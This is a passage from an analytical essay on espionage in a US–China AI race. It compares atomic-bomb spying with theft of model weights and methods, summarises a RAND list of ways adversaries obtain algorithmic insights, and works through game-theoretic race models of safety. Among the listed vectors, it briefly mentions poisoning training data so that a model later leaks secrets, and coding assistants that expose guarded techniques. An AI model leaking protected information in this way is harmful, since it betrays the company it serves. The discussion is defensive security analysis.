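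Other historians think China mattered more. Kim Donggil (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, dates Stalin's change of mind to the end of January 1950 and connects it with the treaty negotiations between Moscow and Beijing that month. A similar Wilson Center essay, *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War*, follows the bargaining day by day. China wanted to take back the port of Lüshun and a railway that the Soviet Union was using. On 28 January Moscow accepted this in principle, but added a clause that would let it share both if either country became involved in a war in Asia. Two days later Stalin endorsed the invasion. The essay treats the clause as his most important reason.

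In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Kim and Stueck discuss a document published in 2005 that Kim reads as evidence that Stalin wanted the Americans entangled in a limited Asian war. If he did, he didn't need a bomb to keep them out. Other scholars reply that he approved the invasion plan only after Kim Il Sung assured him that the South would fall before Washington could react.

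The bomb was therefore probably one of several reasons Stalin agreed to the war, and nobody can show that he would have refused without it. The theft may have brought the war forward, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it caused the war.

### Weights, ideas and judgement

Model weights have no close counterpart in this history. A spy who stole a finished bomb would have given Moscow only that bomb, but a government with stolen weights can run as many copies of the model as its chips can hold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits in the memory of 13 to 25 Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could hold more than 3,000 copies.

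Chips limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, just as fissile material limited what Moscow could do with a stolen bomb design. But Soviet spies also supplied a design that suited poor ore, and AI spies might supply algorithms that get more out of fewer or weaker chips. That could undermine governments' attempts to hold a rival back by restricting its supply of chips.

The closest match to the bomb design is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an algorithmic insight. Their RAND report, published on 20 July 2026, rests on a literature review and on a workshop held in San Francisco in May 2025, with follow-up interviews. It lists 44 ways in which an adversary could obtain such insights, in nine categories. Most also apply to weights, and RAND had described them in an earlier report on weight security. Six are new, because people can communicate an insight in a way that they cannot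 communicate a file of several terabytes. An adversary can:

- coax the insight out of an employee in conversation
- learn it from someone who has left the company
- watch or listen from outside the building
- watch or listen from inside it
- read a screen over somebody's shoulder
- corrupt training data so that a model later gives the insight away.

Not every insight is this easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. They find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so the best ideas may also be among the easiest to steal. Some insights lose their value within weeks, because someone else discovers them or something better replaces them, while others may stay exclusive for years. A thief who can't use an insight could still sell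 it to someone better equipped.

A company's own AI tools may give spies another channel. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee a technique the company meant to keep from him. Security staff at frontier companies told the RAND team that they increasingly worry about this. A spy with an ordinary engineering job might learn a good deal by asking the assistant.

Above all, the report recommends dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people or machines hold a complete insight, though it does not say which insights deserve protection. It sets out five levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker. The fourth should stop most routine operations by the leading cyber powers, which are about what a hundred specialists could mount in a year with up to $10 million. The strongest states can run more than a hundred of these a year. The fifth might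 stop an operation equivalent to a thousand specialists working for years with up to $1 billion, which such states reserve for a handful of targets. Companies could adopt the first two levels quickly and begin on the third now. The top two would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, limits on travel and perhaps government help, so the report advises any company that may need them to start planning early.

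Compartments might also separate news of a result from the method behind it, though the RAND team did not set out to study this. A company would find it hard to hide from its staff that a new model has beaten its target, but it could hide how the training team did it. A spy in another team could then report the result but not the method. This is plausible at the middle levels of protection, but at the top levels the restrictions on talking, travelling and working from home would block much of the news as well.

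Research judgement is the hardest thing to steal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes how doctoral students acquire a "taste" for good problems by watching how an adviser reacts to their ideas. Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, reports that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced students, who have much better taste than beginners. Nobody has measured whether the best laboratory has a similar advantage over the second best. Even bringing people over may not help. After the Second World War, distrust in Moscow limited the usefulness of George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two spies whom the Soviet Union had brought out of the United States. A company that openly hires a rival's researcher probably gets more from him than an intelligence service that smuggles him out.

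This protection could weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. A model that has learned to choose good experiments has some of the laboratory's judgement in its weights, so a thief who copied the weights would get that judgement too. Stealing the automated researcher that Leopold Aschenbrenner fears losing would therefore do more damage than stealing any set of documents.

### What theft would do to a lead of several months

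Epoch AI estimates that the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, a reasonable figure for working out what a theft would do to it. The figure lies within the range of estimates made in 2026, and a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gave seven to ten months.

Suppose two rivals improve at the same pace, with one seven months behind, and the follower's spies copy the weights of the leader's newest model on the day it finishes training. The follower draws level at once, but the stolen model does not improve. After three months it is three months behind the leader, and after seven the follower's own models have caught up with it. The follower is then no better off than it would have been without the theft, except for whatever it gained by using the model in the meantime. To stay close, the spies would have to keep stealing new models. With a theft every four months, the follower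 would be between zero and four months behind, or two on average.

Stolen methods take effect more slowly, but their benefit lasts longer. Compute grows about fivefold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, for a combined gain of about fifteenfold. At that rate, seven months of progress equals a factor of 15^(7/12), or nearly 4.9, which is about 2.6 from compute multiplied by about 1.9 from algorithms. Stealing all seven months of algorithmic progress would therefore close ln 3 / ln 15 of the lead, or about 41 per cent, cutting it from seven months to just over four.

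| What the spies bring home | Gap at once | Gap after three months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| News only | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Weights, once | 0 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Weights, every four months | 0 | 3 months | 0 to 4 months |
| All current methods, once | 7 months | about 4 months | about 4 months |

The last row assumes that the follower can train a new model with the stolen methods within three months, and that its researchers then match the leader's pace. It also assumes that the gap has the same mix of causes as progress in general. That may well be wrong, and how much spies could gain depends on why the follower is behind. If Chinese developers train with a fifth of the compute, that alone would explain a gap of about seven months. Their methods would already be as good as the American ones, and there would be little left to steal. If they have more chips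 than that, their methods must be worse and the theft would help more.

The table doesn't account for the fact that a stolen model can speed up the follower's own research. It also leaves out unreleased models that are better than any public one, so the true gap may be larger than seven months and the follower may have more to gain from theft.

The victim may also lose track of its own lead. After Fuchs's exposure, Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who sat on the committee linking the American armed forces to the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated the most the Soviet Union could have achieved with the stolen material. He assumed that serious work had begun by 1943 and concluded that Soviet stockpiles might equal or exceed the American ones, and that hydrogen bombs might already be in production. At the end of 1950 the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs and the United States had 298, and neither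 had a hydrogen bomb. Loper had ignored good CIA information to the contrary. A government that discovers a theft of AI methods could make the same mistake, because it knows what the thief might have taken but not what the thief has done with it.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A country can gain some of a rival's AI capability without spying. Distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers, requires only customer accounts. American officials and companies accused Chinese developers of using it this way in 2026, and Beijing rejected the accusations. The technique itself is legitimate. According to the 2025 piece in The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek used it to transfer its R1 model's reasoning ability to its own smaller models.

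Anthropic alleges that such copying involved 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. If each exchange produced a thousand words, the total would be 16 billion words, less than a fifth of one per cent of the text in a main training run on ten trillion words. That is too little to replace the main run, so a developer still has to build a strong base model with its own chips. But it is a useful amount for post-training, where a relatively small number of good examples can change how a model behaves. This estimate is consistent with the White House science adviser's concession that the copies fall short of the originals.

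Distillation gives the copier some of a model's capability but little information that any other customer could not find out, which is almost the reverse of what watching provides. It works only on models the company has released. If the accusations are true, the seven-month gap already includes whatever Chinese developers have gained this way, and expelling every spy would not widen it. A government that notices a rival catching up may also blame spies for gains that came through ordinary customer accounts, or blame copying for what the rival invented.

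### Could a rule separate watching from taking?

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to draw such a line in September 2015. According to the White House summary of Xi's visit, they agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets and other business information by computer intrusion to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The two sides also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up high-level talks on cybercrime with a hotline. The understanding did not restrict spying for national security, so in effect each state could still watch the other.

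Evidence on China's compliance is mixed. Within a month of the understanding, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into several American technology and pharmaceutical companies. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful Chinese intrusions, but it said the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. The reorganisation of the Chinese military and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014 may also have contributed, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was violating the understanding, although he thought the number of attacks had dropped considerably since 2015. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology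 companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, an accusation Beijing denied.

The 2015 understanding may have reduced commercial theft for a few years, perhaps because it came with a threat of sanctions, but it did not end the theft. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because the 2015 wording depends on the thief's purpose and a frontier model is both a commercial product and a possible military asset. A government that stole one could say that it wanted to protect itself. Yet in both countries it is mostly companies that build these models, so an intelligence service would normally have to give a stolen training method to a company to make use of it, and that company would gain a competitive advantage. One government could call the theft legitimate spying and the other could call it a clear breach, and both would be fair readings of the text.

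The rule would also be hard to enforce. An investigator who finds an intruder in a laboratory's message archive can see which files he opened, but not whether his employers wanted to learn the date of the next training run or to copy the last one. The 2015 terms cover only computer intrusion, so they would not apply to a recruited employee, who is likely to be the best source for ideas. It is also unclear how they would apply to questions put to a public model.

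A narrower rule might work better if it covered a specific object, whatever the purpose of taking it. Two governments could agree not to copy model weights for any reason, without restricting the reading of each other's messages. Weights are a distinct file, and copying them leaves a trace that a careful company can look for, since two terabytes take almost two days to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The rule would match the first threshold on the ladder of hostile acts that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, where spying ends and sabotage begins. But it would not protect information about methods, and on the figures above, stealing methods narrows the lead for longest.

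## Do rivals who can see each other behave more safely?

If spies brought home only news of a rival's progress, the lead would not change, but the news might still make each side build its systems more or less carefully. Economists and political scientists study this question with simple mathematical models of a race, in which each side decides how much speed to give up for safety. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in these models, so they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do. They are useful because anyone who uses them to argue that openness makes a race safer, or more dangerous, has to state the assumptions behind the claim.

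### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

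Now let two teams know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's system works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the laggard. Overtaking therefore pays only if

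s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without tempting the laggard to cut corners and overtake. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins at that level, and if Δ/e is more than 1 it takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it in one sentence instead of with the inequality. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it, as the extreme case of a more general model.

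With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could win by setting its safety just below 0.2, but that would be worth just under 0.2, and conceding is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Had the leader chosen 0.7, the laggard could have won with safety just below 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.28 it would get by conceding. If the lead halves to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.25. If enmity then rises to 0.9, safety falls to about 0.17. These two changes raise the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 75 and then 83.

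*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* bases its safety case against spying partly on this model, and the formula supports its claims about the lead and enmity. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, and raising enmity by half cuts it by a third. The essay also treats learning a rival's position as dangerous in itself. Testing that claim requires comparing these results with what the teams would do if they could not see each other.

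### What knowing the rival's position changes

Armstrong and colleagues make that comparison by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. They then work out the teams' best choices when no team knows any capability, even its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. With two teams that each know only their own capability, a team of capability x chooses safety x/(1 + e), again capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful.

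Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity of 0.6:

| Range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that might be either strong or weak has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners on safety would make disaster more likely if it did win. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their own models have moved away from it, and better security would not bring it back. Spying on a rival moves a team from the third column of the table to the fourth, so the difference between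 those columns shows the effect of spying.

In the lower row, seeing the rival makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is careless only when both teams are weak, and the chance that both fall in the bottom tenth of the range is 1 per cent. If each can also see the other's capability, the winner is careless when the two are close, and the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19 per cent.

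In the upper row, though, seeing the rival helps. A team with capability 0.6 that cannot see its rival chooses safety of 0.375, even if the rival has no capability. If it could see that the rival had none, it would take every precaution. At this level of enmity, openness is safer when µ is below about 1.6, and secrecy is safer above that. *Racing to the Precipice* states without qualification in its abstract that danger rises with information, but later notes that public knowledge can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low.

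All these cases assume that both sides see equally well, but some American analysts believe that Beijing sees more than Washington does. The model can be adapted to cover this. In one example, µ is 1, enmity is 0.6, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.6. If neither can see the other, the leader chooses safety of 0.5 and wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If both can see, the lead of 0.2 allows safety of only 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If only the laggard can see, and the leader doesn't suspect it, the leader still chooses 0.5, and the laggard knows it can win with safety just below 0.3. Winning this way is worth more to the laggard than the 0.2 it would get by conceding, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster is slightly over 70 per cent. A laggard with capability of only 0.4 would concede even with perfect information, so one-sided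 spying does this kind of harm only when the spying side is already close.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability. If the two sides' performance levels, meaning capability minus safety, are k₁ and k₂, the first side wins with probability

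exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. With a performance gap of 0.2, the better side wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 98 per cent if m is 20. When m is 20, two evenly matched sides are each tempted to cut safety, because a cut of 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about five percentage points. When m is 2, the same cut raises it by half a point, and most of the temptation disappears.

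Emery-Xu and colleagues find that seeing the rival makes the race riskier only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, this happens above m = 6. Below that, a side that sees a close rival still takes care, while a weak side that cannot see its rival keeps cutting corners. Above it, the added risk may still be modest. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a perfectly decisive race give about a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether or not the rivals can see each other.

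Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of work would gain. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect this with a growing willingness to take risks, including the decision to go ahead with the first test despite physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, spies' reports would encourage caution most in the early years, when nobody knows which methods will work, and do the most harm near an intelligence recursion, when each side believes that a small advantage will settle everything. Deterrence through visibility depends on good reports at that later stage.

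In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides take fewer precautions when either side's carelessness can cause a disaster than when only the winner's can, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. A government that copied a rival's model weights would have a dangerous system without having won the race, so theft would probably push the rivals towards this worse case.

### The laggard who gambles

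A close race is dangerous in both of these models, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that it can be safer than a lopsided one. In their model, each side has one of three levels of knowledge and can see both its own level and the other's. In each period, a side has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A side that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A side that has reached the top level can deploy safely.

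A laggard that is about to lose has little reason to wait. If a win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, as they assume, then e measures the laggard's enmity towards its rival. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys its crude version now. Deploying has probability a of ending the race, by victory or disaster, and probability d of causing a disaster. Conceding is worth −e and deploying is worth −d − e(1 − a), so deploying is better when e × a is greater than d. If d is 11 per cent and a is 30 per cent, a laggard with enmity of 0.6 deploys, because 0.18 is more than 0.11, but one with enmity of 0.3 concedes, because 0.09 is less.

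This simplifies the calculation, but the full result depends on the same product. When enmity is high and the laggard's crude technology is fairly effective, catching up lowers the overall risk because the laggard can then achieve the same performance more safely. In one illustration, the chance that the laggard's deployment causes a disaster drops from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. A less hostile or less capable laggard waits while it is behind and deploys only after catching up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous.

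Theft could therefore reduce the danger between two bitter rivals if it gives the laggard real understanding. In this model, more knowledge brings both more power and better control. Stolen weights would bring the power at once, but the thief might understand the system no better than before, which is closer to the laggard's reckless gamble than to catching up. Stolen methods fit the model better. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts that narrowing the gap might sometimes lower the risk but concludes, without estimating either effect, that the extra enmity from spying would outweigh this.

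Stafford and colleagues also consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two bitter rivals at the same level would take fewer risks than if one lagged, but weak laggards could become strong enough to gamble. A leader that would soon lose its advantage would have a reason to use it quickly.

Even stolen safety research can do harm in this model. When enmity is low, at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Slightly above that, the laggard holds back. A technique that cut the chance from 18 to 16 per cent would make each attempt safer, but it would also lead the laggard to start making attempts, which would raise the overall risk. A technique that made the technology much safer would not have this drawback.

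In all three models, more enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. The models differ on whether a narrow lead is dangerous, so an argument against spying has firmer theoretical support if it rests on the resentment that spying causes. Enmity is an input to the models, so historical evidence is needed to judge how much resentment spying adds between governments that already fear each other.

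### What a side does when it cannot see

Whether spies' reports make a race safer depends a good deal on whether governments without them would assume the worst or weigh the odds. The commenter under *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* thought that a project which cannot see its rival must assume that the two are level. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a project that assumed this would set Δ to zero and take no precautions. If both sides did so, disaster would be certain, and almost anything they learned about each other could only help. But a team in the model that cannot see its rival weighs how likely each level of rival capability is. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.6, a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety of 0.5, because it is probably ahead.

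The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals who cannot see each other assume the worst. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The American air force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure by Moscow might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

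Fear of an unseen rival also drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Good espionage in Germany might have changed his decision. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. In both cases a false belief about a rival started the effort, which continued after the belief was corrected, perhaps because the programme had by then acquired other purposes.

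Secrecy has sometimes kept a rivalry from becoming a race. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without testing one in public. Its neighbours and the superpowers did not know how far it had got, and they never responded with a race. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched its satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the United States was close behind, and President Eisenhower gave his own delayed satellite project higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not an independent test of it.

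### When one side can attack

In the race models, a worried state can respond to its rival only by speeding up. A frightened government might also attack, and political scientists model that decision separately.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that considers a military investment large enough to change the balance of power, such as a nuclear programme. Monteiro explains the reasoning in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*. If rivals could see the state decide to invest, they would attack before the investment made the state stronger. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so peace holds. If the investment can escape notice, the state may try to complete it before its rivals can respond. The rivals know that too, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. In a guest post on The Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to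 the Iraq War. After the invasion of 2003, the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme.

An example with invented numbers shows the role of spying in the argument. Suppose that running a secret programme lowers a state's payoff by 0.2, and that success raises it by 1. An attack destroys any programme and also lowers the victim's payoff by 0.5, whether or not the victim had a programme. The rival always attacks if its spies find one.

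If the rival has no spies, only the fear of an attack on suspicion restrains the state. In equilibrium, the rival attacks on suspicion 80 per cent of the time, and the state expects to lose 0.4 whether or not it starts a programme. If the rival has spies with an even chance of finding a programme, it needs to attack only 20 per cent of the time when they find nothing. A secret programme brings a net gain of 0.8 if it succeeds and a loss of 0.7 if it is discovered. Once the chance of discovery passes 53 per cent, or 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), the state expects to lose by starting one even if the rival never attacks without evidence, and both programmes and attacks disappear. The same condition governs deterrence by sabotage.

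This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that spying keeps the peace. It doesn't require perfect spies, but it does require that they raise no false alarms, and real sources do raise them. It also requires that the dangerous step be a choice a state could decline, that an attack would stop the programme, and that the state believes its rival would attack. AI doesn't fit the condition that the step be a choice well. Debs and Monteiro distinguish military investments from shifts in power caused by economic growth, which scholars have long considered sufficient to cause preventive war. AI progress has elements of both. A government could decline to start a crash programme for superintelligence, but it could hardly tell its companies to stop improving products that customers pay for. If the shift in power comes mostly from ordinary commercial progress, spies would show a rival what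 was coming, but the leader would have no easy way to hold back.

Ignorance might be safer when a rival is about to pull ahead. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee how power will shift, and instead has them estimate future shifts from past and present strength. Shifts in power still cause war in this model, but less often than earlier models predicted, because a state that isn't sure it will fall behind has less reason to fight now. An accurate report that a rival will be dominant in two years might remove this restraint.

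Similar doubts divide writers on AI. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence arrives when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies skimp on safety. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. Spying would help with this problem only if leaders trusted the reports more than their own fears.

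Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so each side may believe it would win a war. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its computers. Hacking that gives one government a clearer view of its rival can therefore leave the rival mistaken about its own strength.

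A state deciding whether to attack also needs to know what its rival would do with greater power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models two states, one of which is approaching a decisive advantage and tries to signal beforehand that it would not use it to dominate the other. The weaker state may attack first if it doesn't believe the signal. A report that a training run has finished doesn't show what the rival intends. A source who hears what officials plan to do with the finished system might help, though plans can change once the rival has the advantage.

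### Leaked plans

*Information Leakage Forces Cooperation* (1989), by the economist Akihiko Matsui, is about spying on plans. Two players repeat the same game without end, and each starts by choosing a complete strategy, a rule for what to do after anything the other might do. There is a small chance that one player learns the other's strategy before play begins and can change its own in response. Matsui showed that if the chance is small enough, but not zero, the players end up with an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Without leaks, they can also remain stuck in many worse outcomes.

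Suppose two governments are racing and both would prefer to stop, but neither wants to stop alone. One secretly plans to pause for a year. If the rival pauses in the same year, it will stay paused for as long as the rival does. Otherwise, it will go back to racing. If the rival's spies steal the plan, the rival sees that it can end the race by pausing too, and does so. If the plan stays secret, the first government loses one year's advantage and nothing else changes. In an endless game, even a small chance of ending the race permanently far outweighs that loss, so the race cannot be stable.

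The argument works only if the players are very patient. Suppose that racing is worth 1 a year to each government, mutual restraint is worth 3, and a government loses 1 by pausing alone for a year. If the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, the rule takes about 50 years to make up for that loss. If the chance is 10 per cent, it takes about five. The government must also stick to its rule after the theft, and the game must never end. Somebody may win an AI race outright, which would end the game, so Matsui's result applies better to the long rivalry before an intelligence recursion than to the final months. The result does show a use for spies that the race models miss, since a stolen promise may be more believable than a public one. However, a government that expected its plans to leak could also write false ones.

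### Spying in recent models of an AI race

Emery-Xu and colleagues name espionage as one way in which rivals' capabilities become public, but they take what each side knows as given and leave modeling espionage to future research. Work on AI races from 2025 and 2026 fills little of this gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when pausing or racing would serve two states' own interests, and how much they must stand to lose from a race before a pause is the better choice, but the states in its model can only pause or race, not spy.

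Theft appears more often in the arguments accompanying the models than in their equations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase much of a state's lead. In its payoff table, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 3, the same as if both had held back, so it gains nothing by racing alone. This payoff is based largely on the risk of losing control of AI, and theft is a further reason to doubt that a lead would last.

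*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma about espionage for an American project to build superintelligence. Successful spying may let rivals keep pace, leaving the project with no lasting advantage, but if spying fails, the project may provoke a military attack. As evidence for the risk of attack, the paper cites a war game in which states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players in a war game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about real governments. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which spies report the project's progress accurately but steal few of its methods. A rival would then know that it was behind and could not catch up, which might frighten it more than ignorance would.

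*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to quantifying the value of watching a rival. It models when one of two states that have agreed not to race would break the agreement. It assigns a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, U to winning the race, and 0 to a catastrophe. If the other side detects cheating at once, the cheater's chance of winning the resulting race is close to one half. If detection is slow, it may be much higher.

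Suppose that winning is worth 2, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and, for simplicity, losing is worth nothing. Suppose also that an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With fast detection, a state that cheats has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 and the state keeps its word. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.44 and the state breaks the agreement. Cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of winning passes about 56 per cent, so even a slight delay in detection could matter. If winning were worth 3, the state would cheat even with instant detection. The model does not specify how the agreement is checked, but a well-placed spy could shorten the delay.

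Theft can also prevent rivals from reaching an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A laggard that already steals the leader's discoveries has less reason to give up the dangerous technology in exchange for them, and each theft also changes the gap on which the pact depends.

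The table sets out what follows in each model if spies supply the kind of information it deals with.

| Model | What the spies bring | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | News of the rival's capability | More danger if capabilities vary widely, but less if they vary little and enmity is below its maximum |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Methods, which shrink a known lead | More danger |
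| Emery-Xu and colleagues | News of the rival's capability | Less danger, except in highly decisive races |
| Stafford and colleagues | Methods, which let the laggard catch up | Less danger if the laggard is both hostile and capable, otherwise more |
| Debs and Monteiro | News that the rival has started a programme | Less risk of preventive war |
| Matsui | The rival's strategy | Cooperation, if the game never ends |
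| *The Manhattan Trap* | Methods or weights | No lasting lead for the first state, and less reason for others to attack it |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Early news of cheating | Less reason to break an agreement |
| *The IAEA Solution* | Discoveries the leader could have traded | Less reason for the laggard to accept a pact |

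## Do rivals accept being watched or arm against it?

The race models treat what each side can see as fixed, but real governments can change it. A government that discovers foreign spies may ignore them, complain, arrest them, seal off the project or spy back harder. An informal transparency regime lasts only while both sides mostly ignore each other's spies. The best evidence that they might comes from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union came to accept American spy satellites soon after an American spy plane had wrecked a summit.

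### How Moscow came to accept satellites

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to photograph each other's territory from the air by agreement. Khrushchev dismissed it as an espionage plot, and Eisenhower then authorised secret flights by the U-2, an aircraft meant to fly above the reach of Soviet defences. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) reports that Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from the start. Moscow protested, but no Soviet fighter or missile could yet reach its altitude, so the flights went on for nearly four years.

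After a U-2 flight on 9 April 1960, Eisenhower wanted to pause the flights until he met Khrushchev in Paris that May. CIA officials asked for one more mission, the first to cross the whole Soviet Union. Bad weather delayed it, and Eisenhower extended the deadline to 1 May. That day a Soviet missile brought the plane down. The American government claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive and recovered the camera and film. In Paris he demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the talks collapsed.

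The summit might have failed anyway. Sislin and Caddell call it doomed, and they suspect Khrushchev exaggerated his anger for political gain. But he had put up with the flights while he could not stop them, and he chose to make an issue of them once he had a captured pilot to show the world.

During the same quarrel, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, remarked that Soviet satellites probably crossed France every day without his permission. Khrushchev answered that he minded only a craft over the Soviet Union "with a man in it", and Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. On 19 August an American plane caught a capsule of film from CORONA, the first satellite to photograph the Soviet Union successfully. Moscow did not protest. The next day's New York Times reported the capture of the capsule, but not the capsule's purpose, on the same front page as Powers's ten-year sentence.

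Soviet diplomats still tried to outlaw spying from space. According to a newspaper report of September 1962, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, Washington had rejected a Soviet demand to ban spacecraft with "espionage" equipment. A few months later a Soviet commentator called an American satellite programme "space espionage". The remark appears in a list that R. J. Smith, a senior CIA official, circulated in 1966. In September 1963 the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations tried to write a ban into a declaration on the law of space. *Surveillance from Space* (1963), a magazine article from what is now the Air & Space Forces Association, describes the Soviet complaints as bitter.

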